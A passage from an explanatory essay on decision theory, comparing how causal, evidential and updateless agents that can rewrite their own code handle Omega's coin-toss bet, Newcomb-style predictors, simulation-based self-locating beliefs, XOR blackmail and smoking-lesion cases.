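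Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent can't foresee all its later choices. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses a response to each observation separately. The theorem for UDT 1.0 requires a stricter assumption about fairness. Let m be an act by which the agent forces itself to do b in some later situation, and let m′ be an act that looks the same from outside but forces nothing. The assumption is that

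E(U | m) = E(U | m′, and the agent does b in the later situation)

In words, rewriting yourself to do b is worth exactly as much as pretending to, if you were going to do b anyway.

Alice's game is an exception to this rule. If she forces her successor to defect, her expected gain is $5, because her choice is no evidence about Bob's side. If her successor is an updateless agent that defects by its own choice, Bob's updateless agent almost certainly defects too, and her expected gain is about $0. Updateless EDT therefore doesn't always preserve itself either. An updateless EDT agent in Alice's place would rewrite itself as a defector, because leaving itself unchanged is worth only $4.

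Updateless EDT preserves itself in the late switch, provided that Omega is equally good at predicting agents that rewrite themselves and agents that don't. An updateless agent then gains nothing by rewriting itself on Tuesday, because forcing itself to pay is worth the same as being an agent that would pay anyway.

The theorem for UDT 1.0 is also limited to rewrites that each change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes this requirement by allowing an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

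Even an agent that satisfies these assumptions might want to change if it distrusts its prior. Imagine that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. An updateless agent pays forever, and so does a Son of EDT that switched before learning how the coin landed. One supporter of a compromise argues that an agent should eventually accept facts like how the coin landed. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be, so it may prefer a successor that gradually adopts them. A strict defender of UDT replies that such a successor gives up bets that were good according to the agent's own prior.

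*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an earlier essay in the same series as *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, proposes Son of EDT as a possible alternative to UDT. When an EDT agent commits itself, it can use everything it knows at that point, including any mathematics it has worked out. But an agent that can rewrite itself freely from the moment it is created may commit itself while it knows almost nothing, and would then probably inherit many of UDT's problems, according to the essay. For this reason, *Pitfalls* recommends that AI designers either withhold the ability to self-modify at first or build agents that don't initially want to use it.

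UDT leaves the choice of prior to whoever builds the agent. *Coherent Care*, an essay largely sympathetic to UDT, considers this a real drawback, because the recommendations of CDT and EDT depend only on the agent's current state and options. Son of EDT inherits its prior from its parent at the switch, whereas the designer of an agent that is updateless from the start has to decide what it should believe before it has seen anything, including which mathematical truths it should already know.

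## Could a causal decision theorist pay if it might be Omega's simulation?

A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday refuses to pay because it is sure that Omega has already made its prediction. It might not be sure of this if Omega predicts by simulating it. Suppose that on Monday evening Omega runs a detailed simulation of the agent through Tuesday and Wednesday. The simulated agent believes that it is Tuesday, that Omega made its prediction yesterday and that it can now rewrite itself. The real agent believes the same things on Tuesday, so an agent with these beliefs can't be sure which of the two it is.

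If it is the simulation, the policy it installs will cause Omega's prediction. Let q be its credence that it is the simulation. Installing the paying policy instead of the refusing one then has these effects:

| Which agent it is | Probability | Effect of installing "pay" instead of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation | q | Omega predicts payment, which gains the real agent ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 |
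| The real agent | 1 − q | The agent loses ½ × $100 = $50 |

Paying is better if

5,000q > 50(1 − q)

which holds when q is above 50/5,050, or about 0.99%. An agent that gives each possibility even odds expects to gain $2,475 by installing the paying policy, half of the $4,950 it would gain from an early switch with a perfect Omega. With a prize of B dollars and a price of c dollars, the threshold is c/(B + c), so an agent at even odds would agree to any price below the prize.

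The agent still ranks its options by what they cause. A simulated agent switches before Omega has made its prediction, so its switch is early and CDT recommends paying. The agent doesn't know whether its own switch is early or late. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same calculation for Newcomb's problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, it values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

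A CDT agent that thinks it might be Omega's simulation could pay on Wednesday without any switch. Suppose that Omega always shows its simulation a coin that landed tails, however the real coin falls. If an agent that sees tails is real, paying loses it $100. If it is the simulation, paying gains the real agent $5,000 in expectation. It therefore pays when q, its probability of being the simulation, is above about 1.96%. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a forum post whose author no longer endorses its general direction, points out that such an agent updates on what it sees without being certain that it is true. The usual calculation, in which both CDT and EDT agents refuse after tails, assumes that they are certain.

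### What the simulation has to be like

A causal decision theorist that might be Omega's simulation pays only if the simulated agent would care about the real agent's money. If it cares only about its own simulated bank balance, paying costs it $100 on simulated tails and brings it nothing, so it refuses whether or not it thinks it is real. It needn't care much, since at even odds of being real or simulated, it pays if it values a dollar for the real agent at more than two cents of its own. Cooper and colleagues include this concern in their model by giving every copy of the agent the same utility function over final outcomes.

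The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. If it could tell, a simulated CDT agent would install the paying policy and the real one would install the refusing policy, so Omega would mispredict the real agent. An Omega that predicts CDT agents accurately by simulating them must therefore keep them from knowing which they are. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin knows which one it is, which can stop CDT from recommending cooperation even though the twins' choices are still correlated.

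Finally, the simulation has to include the switch. Suppose Omega simulates only Wednesday, placing a copy of Monday's agent directly in front of a coin that landed tails. An agent that finds itself on Tuesday, able to rewrite itself, then knows it is real and builds a successor that refuses to pay. The simulated agent, seeing tails and wondering whether it is real, may well pay. Omega would then predict payment when the real agent's successor will refuse, so a simulation this short doesn't reliably predict agents that can switch.

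### Predicting without a simulation

Omega might instead read the agent's source code and prove, without running it, that the agent will install a certain policy. Or it might predict the policy from the agent's past behavior and statistics about similar agents. Neither method simulates the agent making the switch, so an agent that knows how Omega works can tell that it is real. Then q is zero and the agent refuses to pay, whether or not a simulation would care about the real agent's money.

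The difference between the methods isn't always sharp. If Omega can find out what a complicated program does only by running it, then reading the code amounts to simulating the agent. But the difference is clear enough for many predictors. Cooper and colleagues mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor examines the agent's genes. They say that, leaving aside any doubt about where the agent is, CDT recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the agent's birth.

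They suggest an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if Omega runs no simulation. One justification is that what counts as a possible self should depend only on how it behaves or functions. An accurate prediction matches what the agent does, so the agent might treat it as an exact copy.

Applying the argument to a predictor that doesn't simulate the agent is much more controversial than the original. An agent that might be a simulation is uncertain about an ordinary fact, namely whether it is running on Omega's computer. If Omega only consults a table of past behavior, it is hard to see what the agent would be uncertain about, since it has no reason to think it might be an entry in a table. A CDT agent could adopt the belief that it might be one because doing so leads to better results, but better results aren't evidence that the belief is true.

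### How likely the agent is to be the simulation

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Philosophers disagree about what these beliefs should be in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. The researchers wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, since she was certain to wake at least once. "Thirders" think she should give it one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

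Cooper and colleagues show that the same question arises with an imperfect predictor. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 75% of the time because it simulates the agent with probability 1/2 and otherwise fills the box at random. On average, taking one box yields $750,000 and taking both yields $251,000. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

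We can treat Omega in the same way. Suppose that it runs a simulation with probability m and otherwise guesses by tossing a second coin. It is then right with probability (1 + m)/2. A halfer gives the world with a simulation a probability of m and divides this equally between the two agents in it, so q is m/2. A thirder counts one real agent and an average of m simulated ones, so q is m/(1 + m). Setting each value equal to 1/101, the threshold for q, gives the following:

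| Self-locating belief | Credence in being the simulation | Pays if m is above | Omega's accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | m/2 | 1.98% | 50.99% |
| Thirding | m/(1 + m) | 1% | 50.5% |

The thirder's threshold is the same as for an agent that switches early and for an EDT agent that switches late. A halfer using CDT would refuse to pay if Omega were right 50.7% of the time, although agents that pay would do better on average. With a 99% accurate Omega, the credences are 49% and about 49.5%, and both kinds of agent pay.

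### What Cooper and colleagues prove

The agreement between thirding and the early switch is one case of a general result. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that if a problem involves only exact copies of an agent, CDT combined with thirding always permits the best policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this to problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy without copying it exactly.

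They call these parts "dependants." If the agent chooses an act with probability p, a dependant chooses the corresponding act with probability F(p), where F can take many forms. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's following it, which is an evidential standard. For CDT, they test whether a policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it can't do better, judged causally, by choosing any other act at its current decision point.

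Their results need different assumptions about F:

- If F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, the dependant behaves as though it ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and applied a rule to the acts it observed. The agent can then use ordinary thirding, and the best policy is ratifiable.
- If F is only continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models approaches the best policy.
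- If F is differentiable, the agent needs no simulation model. It can assign itself a credence of being each dependant, weighted by how often that dependant acts and how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The best policy is again ratifiable.

The proofs for polynomial and differentiable F use the same test. A policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift of probability towards another act would raise its expected utility. For the late switch, let p be the probability that the agent installs the paying policy. An Omega with accuracy a predicts payment with probability (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p, so the policy is worth

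5,000[(1 − a) + (2a − 1)p] − 50p

Value rises with p, the probability of installing the paying policy, at a rate of 5,000(2a − 1) − 50, where a is Omega's accuracy. This rate is positive for every p when a is above 0.505, so installing the paying policy for certain is the only ratifiable choice. If Omega is 99% accurate, the agent can reach this result by modelling Omega as running one simulation 98% of the time.

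### Permitted policies that are far from the best

Ratifiability can also permit much worse policies. Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice with no memory of her first choice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea scores 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

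F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of herself. With probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of the simulations do, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are ratifiable: always defecting, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability about 0.88, worth about 2.19. Of all the policies available to her, the third is the best and the second is the worst.

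*CDT=EDT=UDT* identifies the missing piece as an agent's ability to coordinate with itself. In a reply to that post, Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a driver on a road with two identical exits who can't remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who expects to leave at every exit infers that the one ahead must be the first. Driving on would then mean leaving at the second exit and getting 0, so the driver leaves now and gets 1, although a policy of always driving on would get 2.

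An agent facing Omega could get stuck in the same way. Suppose that Omega runs two simulations and predicts payment only if both install the paying policy. A CDT agent that expects all its copies to refuse will also refuse, because installing the policy gains it nothing if it is a simulation and loses it $50 in expectation if it is real. But if it expects all its copies to pay, and thinks it is a simulation with probability 2/3, installing the policy is better by about $3,317 in expectation, so both policies are ratifiable. An EDT agent that takes its own choice as evidence about both simulations expects $4,950 from paying and nothing from refusing, so it pays.

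### Where the method breaks down

These results all require F to be continuous. F would not be continuous if Omega predicted payment for agents certain to pay and refusal for all others. Cooper and colleagues prove that when F can be discontinuous, there are problems in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

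They also assume that copies of the agent can randomise independently. To show why, they describe an agent that can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation can each toss their own coin, the best policy is to take a random box, which gains $0.50 on average. If their coin tosses always match, they always take the same box and the agent loses its dollar, so the best policy is to take neither. But as long as a CDT agent's self-locating beliefs leave it some chance of being real, it still prefers to take whichever box the simulation is less likely to have taken, since this seems to offer a profit.

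The best policy is to pay, so the late switch doesn't depend on randomising. Its weak point is the assumption that Omega may have simulated the agent's choice. If a CDT agent is more than about 99% sure that Omega hasn't done so, it has no reason to pay unless it accepts the proposal about identifying with predictions.

### Spohn's causal model

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists can take one box even if they have no doubt about whether they are in a simulation. In the simulation argument, each agent influences either the prediction or its own real act, whereas Spohn argues that a single agent can influence both.

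Spohn's argument separates a decision from the act that carries it out. A decision is a mental state in which the agent's beliefs and desires produce an intention, and it can have effects other than the act. His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, devised by Gregory Kavka in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 to form, by midnight, the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the person drinks.

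If the person decides only at noon, the scan is over and they have no reason to drink. But if they decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The reward is worth far more to them than avoiding the sickness, so deciding to drink is best. Spohn adds that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the person does drink at noon.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the choice of boxes, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put in the million. We can leave the decision out of the causal graph and draw an arrow directly from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn says this arrow represents the common cause of the act and the prediction, the decision the agent is now making, and not causation backwards in time.

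In the model behind Ellery Eells's tickle defence, the common cause is some earlier factor that influences both the prediction and the decision. Spohn agrees with Eells that an agent in that position should take both boxes. He illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, there is no point in resisting the desire, but if the desire itself causes cancer, one should avoid having it.

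### Would Spohn's model cover a late switch?

Spohn's argument works only if the agent sticks to its decision, and one critic objects that an early decision is only a suggestion to one's later self, who still has to choose. An agent that rewrites its own code avoids this problem, because its successor won't reconsider. The decision's timing is a harder problem. In Spohn's causal graphs, a cause always comes before its effect, so a decision the agent makes on Tuesday can't have caused Monday's prediction.

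On Monday, Omega detected some earlier state of the agent that also led to Tuesday's decision, as in Eells's model. In Spohn's theory, the agent is certain what decision situation it is in, so installing a policy gives it no further evidence about the prediction. It therefore refuses to pay, as an ordinary CDT agent does.

Spohn considers a similar objection to his treatment of Newcomb's problem, that the agent seems to start deliberating only in front of the boxes. He replies that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that deliberation reveals this commitment. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

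If our agent was already committed on Monday to installing the paying policy, then its commitment caused the prediction, and rewriting its code on Tuesday only carries out that earlier decision. CDT then recommends paying on ordinary causal grounds, because the agent made the choice that matters before the scan. Spohn's model therefore explains how a late rewriting can follow an early decision, but it gives no reason to pay if the agent first decides after the prediction.

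It is also unclear why a CDT agent would have had this commitment. Spohn suggests that a rational agent has decided early enough "simply by being rational." But an agent that has always judged each choice by its effects from that moment on is just as consistent, and Omega would have found on Monday that it was going to refuse. If the agent examines itself on Tuesday, it will discover a commitment to refuse.

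Spohn's ideal agent is closer to one that follows the CDT policy it would have chosen at birth, because both pay without making an explicit decision before Monday. Both also lack a causal reason to pay if Omega based its prediction on a blueprint drawn up before the agent existed.

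## Does the difference count in favour of evidential reasoning?

EDT agents that switch late finish far richer, on average, than CDT agents that switch late. One-boxers have long argued from a similar gap in Newcomb's problem. In 1981 David Lewis, who thought taking both boxes was right, reported that they taunted people like him by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers still call the one-boxers' argument "Why ain'cha rich?"

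### What the winnings are evidence of

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version of the argument for evidential reasoning. They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers have the higher average return, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. The same reasoning applies on Tuesday. A CDT agent knows that agents who install the paying policy average $4,900 and those who install the refusing policy average $50, but it still installs the refusing policy.

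The CDT agent also acts on values that don't match what it expects to receive. Suppose it is nearly sure that it will refuse, so r, its credence that Omega predicted payment, is 1%. It then values the paying policy at $5,000 × 0.01 − $50 = $0 and the refusing policy at $50. But it believes that if it does install the paying policy, it will win $4,900 on average. An EDT agent avoids this mismatch because it ranks the policies by what it expects to receive given each one.

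Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mismatch can leave an agent worse off. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death perfectly predicts which city the traveller will choose and waits for her there. She can pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give her an even chance of surviving. A CDT agent declines the offer, although it believes it will certainly die without the coin. It treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as though one of the two cities already offers at least an even chance of survival.

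A causal decision theorist can reply by imagining a friend who has read Omega's prediction and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the prediction was, the friend would advise installing the policy of refusing, which saves $50 in expectation. An EDT agent would follow this advice if it knew the prediction, so it would pay up to $4,850 to avoid reading the prediction before it switches.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent can either look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee not to look. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent will pay up to $799,000 not to look. This violates I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence costs next to nothing. A CDT agent looks and takes both boxes. Wells admits that the EDT agents still end up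 richer than the CDT agents, even after paying the fee.

### Did the agents have the same opportunities?

Wells thinks winnings are a sign of good decisions only when the agents had equal opportunities. In his example, an observer has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the agent has blue eyes. Every month a blue-eyed agent takes one box and a green-eyed agent takes both. The blue-eyed agent leaves $1,000 behind each time but still gets much richer because of his eye color.

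Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On Wells's account, agents with the property get a chance at the million, and agents without it rarely do. Omega's scan can be described in the same way. It finds a state that leads agents to pay, which nearly all the EDT agents and few of the CDT agents are in, and Omega sets aside a prize for agents in that state. Among agents that received the same prediction, those that refuse to pay end up $50 better off.

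But eye color has nothing to do with how an agent decides. An agent that knows its eye color learns nothing about it from its choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Wells's example. Omega looks for a certain state only because that state leads to a certain choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem, so they would call it unfair to give a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in some other problem. By this standard Omega is fair, since any agent that predictably pays can win, whatever its reasons.

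The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives such distinctions less weight. He compares Newcomb's predictor, who in effect gives a million to anyone thought to be disposed to take one box, with a demon who does the same for anyone disposed to take both, and finds the two cases completely analogous.

The dispute is over whether Omega's prediction on Monday is part of the agent's circumstances. Wells uses "circumstance" to mean what Lewis called a "dependency hypothesis," a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. By that definition the prediction is part of the agent's circumstances, and CDT agents were unlucky in theirs. An evidential decision theorist can object that the definition already assumes that only causal dependence matters, just as Wells objects that measuring rationality by average return assumes EDT. His reply therefore explains how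 a causal decision theorist can accept the figures, but it doesn't give an evidential decision theorist a reason to stop counting them in favour of evidential reasoning.

### Games in which EDT agents end up poorer

Wells also offers a game where the opportunities are equal and EDT agents still do worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and should obviously take it for free.

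A predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose "free" or "pay" and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free," and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "pay." In the other two cases, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light. The agent sees the light before it chooses, unless it gives up $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor probably forecast "pay," in which case the box holds the check. The agent therefore values paying at about $2,900 and taking the box for free at about $2,700. If the light is off, the values are about −$3,700 and −$3,900. So whatever it saw, it would pay $3,000 for a box it could take for free. Knowing this, it gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the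 box for free. On average it loses $1,000, while a CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

An EDT agent that could bind itself at the start would look at the light, take the box for free and do as well as a CDT agent. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed in 2004 that a theory shouldn't be blamed for bad results that occur only when agents can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham suggests rejecting this principle, and Wells rejects it too. Wells points out that the CDT agents in his game can't bind themselves either, so being unable to bind themselves doesn't explain why only the EDT agents lose money. This is a good reply on behalf of CDT, but it doesn't count against Son of EDT, because an agent that switches before seeing the light can bind itself and Wells's EDT agents can't.

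Ahmed objects that the two kinds of agent in Wells's game don't start in the same position, because each knows what it will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument for EDT is unfair too. The agents also differ in this way on Tuesday, when the EDT agent expects that Omega predicted it would pay and the CDT agent expects that Omega predicted it would refuse.

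Weatherson then gives a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees a fair coin and announces "Up" or "Down." A demon, who can't see the coin but has accurately predicted the player's strategy, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin fell. The player receives:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
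| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT player reasons that if it says "Up," the demon probably foresaw that it would say "Up" either way and is guessing at random, which is worth 34. If it says "Down," the demon probably foresaw this and will guess tails, which is worth 44. The player therefore says "Down," but this lets the demon infer how the coin landed from the announcement. As a result, the player gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall. A version of CDT from Dmitri Gallow recommends "Up" on tails as well, so the demon learns nothing from the announcement and the player averages 127.

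Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow is right. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the EDT player would have the higher average winnings, yet the size of the prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails. Weatherson thinks average winnings measure which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand. EDT tells an agent what to do now, so he thinks its defenders can't coherently appeal to average winnings.

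An EDT player that could choose its whole strategy before seeing the coin would always say "Up" and would also average 127. EDT agents lose money in both games because they choose, or expect to choose, after an observation. Son of EDT avoids these two counterexamples because the late switch comes before the observation that matters. Weatherson's point about averages still applies, because a CDT agent that switched on Sunday also averages $4,900. The winnings are therefore a reason to have the policy of paying, and a reason to favour EDT only as one way of getting that policy.

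### Should a theory recommend itself?

Brian Skyrms called a decision theory "self-recommending" if it would advise its followers to keep using it. CDT fails this test on Sunday, when it advises an agent to become a payer. Yudkowsky and Soares take such failures as evidence against a theory. As far as they know, their own functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, never advises its followers to change in a fair problem, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

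The test result is awkward for anyone who wants to use the late switch to support EDT. Suppose an agent gets only one chance to rewrite itself, and Omega is right 99% of the time. The table shows the most the agent would pay for that chance.

| When the chance comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the scan | $4,850 | $4,850 |
| Tuesday, before news of the coin | $0 | $4,850 |
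| Wednesday, after tails | $0 | $0 |

On Tuesday, CDT recommends that an agent keep using it, but EDT doesn't. An EDT agent can get rich from a late switch only by giving up ordinary EDT. A CDT agent that doesn't switch will refuse to pay, as its successor would.

However, passing the test is weak support for a theory by itself. A theory that required agents to value their present code above everything else would always pass. CDT passes on Tuesday because paying has no benefit by CDT's standards, but whether paying has a benefit is the question in dispute.

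Causal decision theorists can also deny that failing the test is a fault. Simon Burgess pointed out in 2004 that a CDT agent has good reason to bind itself before a prediction. On the view associated with him and James Joyce, an agent whose values haven't changed can rationally want one thing on Sunday and another on Tuesday, because it can affect the scan on Sunday but not on Tuesday. Someone might likewise pay for a vaccine before catching a disease but not afterwards. This reply is coherent and explains both of the CDT agent's choices, though those who think a rational agent's plans must be consistent over time will not accept it.

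Wells allows that a sensible theory might not recommend itself to an agent that expects to become irrational, lose information or change its values. He finds EDT's failure to recommend itself in his game with the light anomalous because the agent expects none of these. CDT's failure on Sunday doesn't fit his list either, but it arises because Omega will examine the agent and reward a certain kind of code, so a CDT agent would gain by having that code. In Wells's game, no one's view of the agent affects what is in the box. The EDT agent wants to bind itself only because it knows that it will later treat its own payment as a good sign.

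### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler case in which an EDT agent would want to bind itself against its own later reasoning. An agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true:

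- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the agent won't pay on receiving the message.

The message explains all this. The case is now called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or," a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

After receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't change whether the scandal has already happened.

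Before the message, EDT gives the opposite advice. An agent with a policy of paying receives the message whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss in millions of dollars is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

An agent with a policy of refusing receives the message only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is

0.004 × 150 = 0.6

The choice of policy provides no evidence about the scandal, which has a 0.4% probability either way. An EDT agent would therefore spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

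The tickle defence doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it is going to pay. The researcher's rule for sending the message creates the correlation. Payment and scandal are independent until the message arrives, and then each rules out the other. The agent can't remove that connection by learning more about its own motives.

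In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent can still protect itself if it switches to updatelessness after the researcher has made the prediction and decided whether to send the message, but before the agent has received anything. At that point, a policy of paying is evidence that the message is on its way, but still not evidence about the scandal, so the agent binds itself to refuse. A CDT agent that switches then does the same. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that XOR blackmail is therefore no reason to prefer CDT to EDT, since we want agents to be updateless in any case.

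Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "managing the news." However, they offer a case without an unusual predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory of each round after it ends.

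John sees red. If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, this may be the second round and he may have seen green in the first, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance of torture is only 50%. His overall credence in torture if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%, so under EDT he should pay, even though the payment only gets him a less informative light. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this conclusion depends on a disputed view of self-locating beliefs. As in XOR blackmail, an EDT agent that could choose its policy before the first light would decide not to pay, because its choice of policy would give it no evidence about the coin.

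### A harmless patch that is a symptom of a fault

Suppose an agent can install a patch that makes it run faster. The patch is worth $100 and has no harmful effects. One agent in ten has a hidden fault that will cost it $10,000 whether or not it installs the patch. The fault also affects how agents weigh changes to their own code, so 90% of faulty agents install the patch and only 30% of healthy ones do.

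By Bayes' rule, an agent that installs the patch has a 25% chance of being faulty, and an agent that declines has a chance of about 1.6%. In dollars, EDT values the two options at

V(install) = 100 − 0.25 × 10,000 = −2,400

V(decline) = −0.0156 × 10,000 ≈ −156

so an EDT agent that accepts these figures declines a useful improvement. A CDT agent installs the patch, because doing so is better by $100 whether or not it is faulty.

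An EDT agent declines the patch for the same kind of reason that it pays Omega. In both cases it gives up a small benefit for good news about something it can't affect, if the news shifts the relevant probability by more than one percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper. They turn an EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem into its model of a case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer by renaming the variables.

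But the two groups' winnings differ because Omega predicts payment for most EDT agents and few CDT agents. The fault is unrelated to which theory an agent follows, so a tenth of each group has it. EDT agents all decline the patch and lose $1,000 on average, while CDT agents all install it and lose $900. In this case, the "why aren't you rich?" argument favours CDT.

An evidential decision theorist has a good answer. If all EDT agents decline, the patch and the fault are uncorrelated among them, so the figures of 90% and 30% must describe agents that decide in some other way. An EDT agent that knows this shouldn't apply the figures to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this criticism of the smoking case and recommend that philosophers stop using the case.

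In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tries to repair the example by imagining equal numbers of two types of robot. One type values smoking at +10, and the other values it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and will destroy them all, whether or not they smoke. Each robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots use their values to make decisions, but the part of them that holds their beliefs has no access to those values. A robot can learn its type only from what it does, so it can't use the tickle defence. All the robots also smoke at random on rare occasions, so every act has some probability.

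If EDT smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be evidence that they would be destroyed, so they would stop. If they smoked only at random, as the other robots do, smoking would not be evidence of destruction, so they would start. They settle at a rate in between, which is about one and a half times the random rate when there are equal numbers of each type. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that doesn't, and the extra ten points of risk exactly cancel the pleasure of smoking. CDT smoke-lovers always smoke, gain 10, and are no more likely to be destroyed.

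We can replace smoking with the patch by supposing that the patch is worth 10 to faulty agents and −1 to healthy ones. EDT agents then almost never install it, even when it would benefit them. Switching early helps in XOR blackmail, but not here. Demski notes that an updateless agent has no useful earlier point of view to adopt, because the robot was already one type or the other when it was created.

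One reader of the post responded with payoffs that favour EDT. Suppose a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if it is going to be destroyed and loses 90 if it isn't, and the other type never has a reason to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it is equally likely to be either type values smoking at −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover, will be destroyed and gains 10. Smoking is in fact better for it, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover. Another reader replied that CDT gives the right advice to an agent that doesn't know its type, and that the EDT agent is using information it wasn't meant to have in this problem.

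Demski admits that his robots are badly designed and that he has no example with a better design, so the case against EDT is weaker than the simple version of the patch suggests. It still matters for the late switch because it separates two reasons for paying Omega. The first is that paying is good news about the prediction. The second is that the prediction depends on how the agent decides, which isn't true of a fault or a smoke-lover's serial number. Followers of functional decision theory act on the second reason, so they pay Omega and also install the patch. Someone can therefore be convinced that the agent should pay on Tuesday without becoming an evidential decision theorist.

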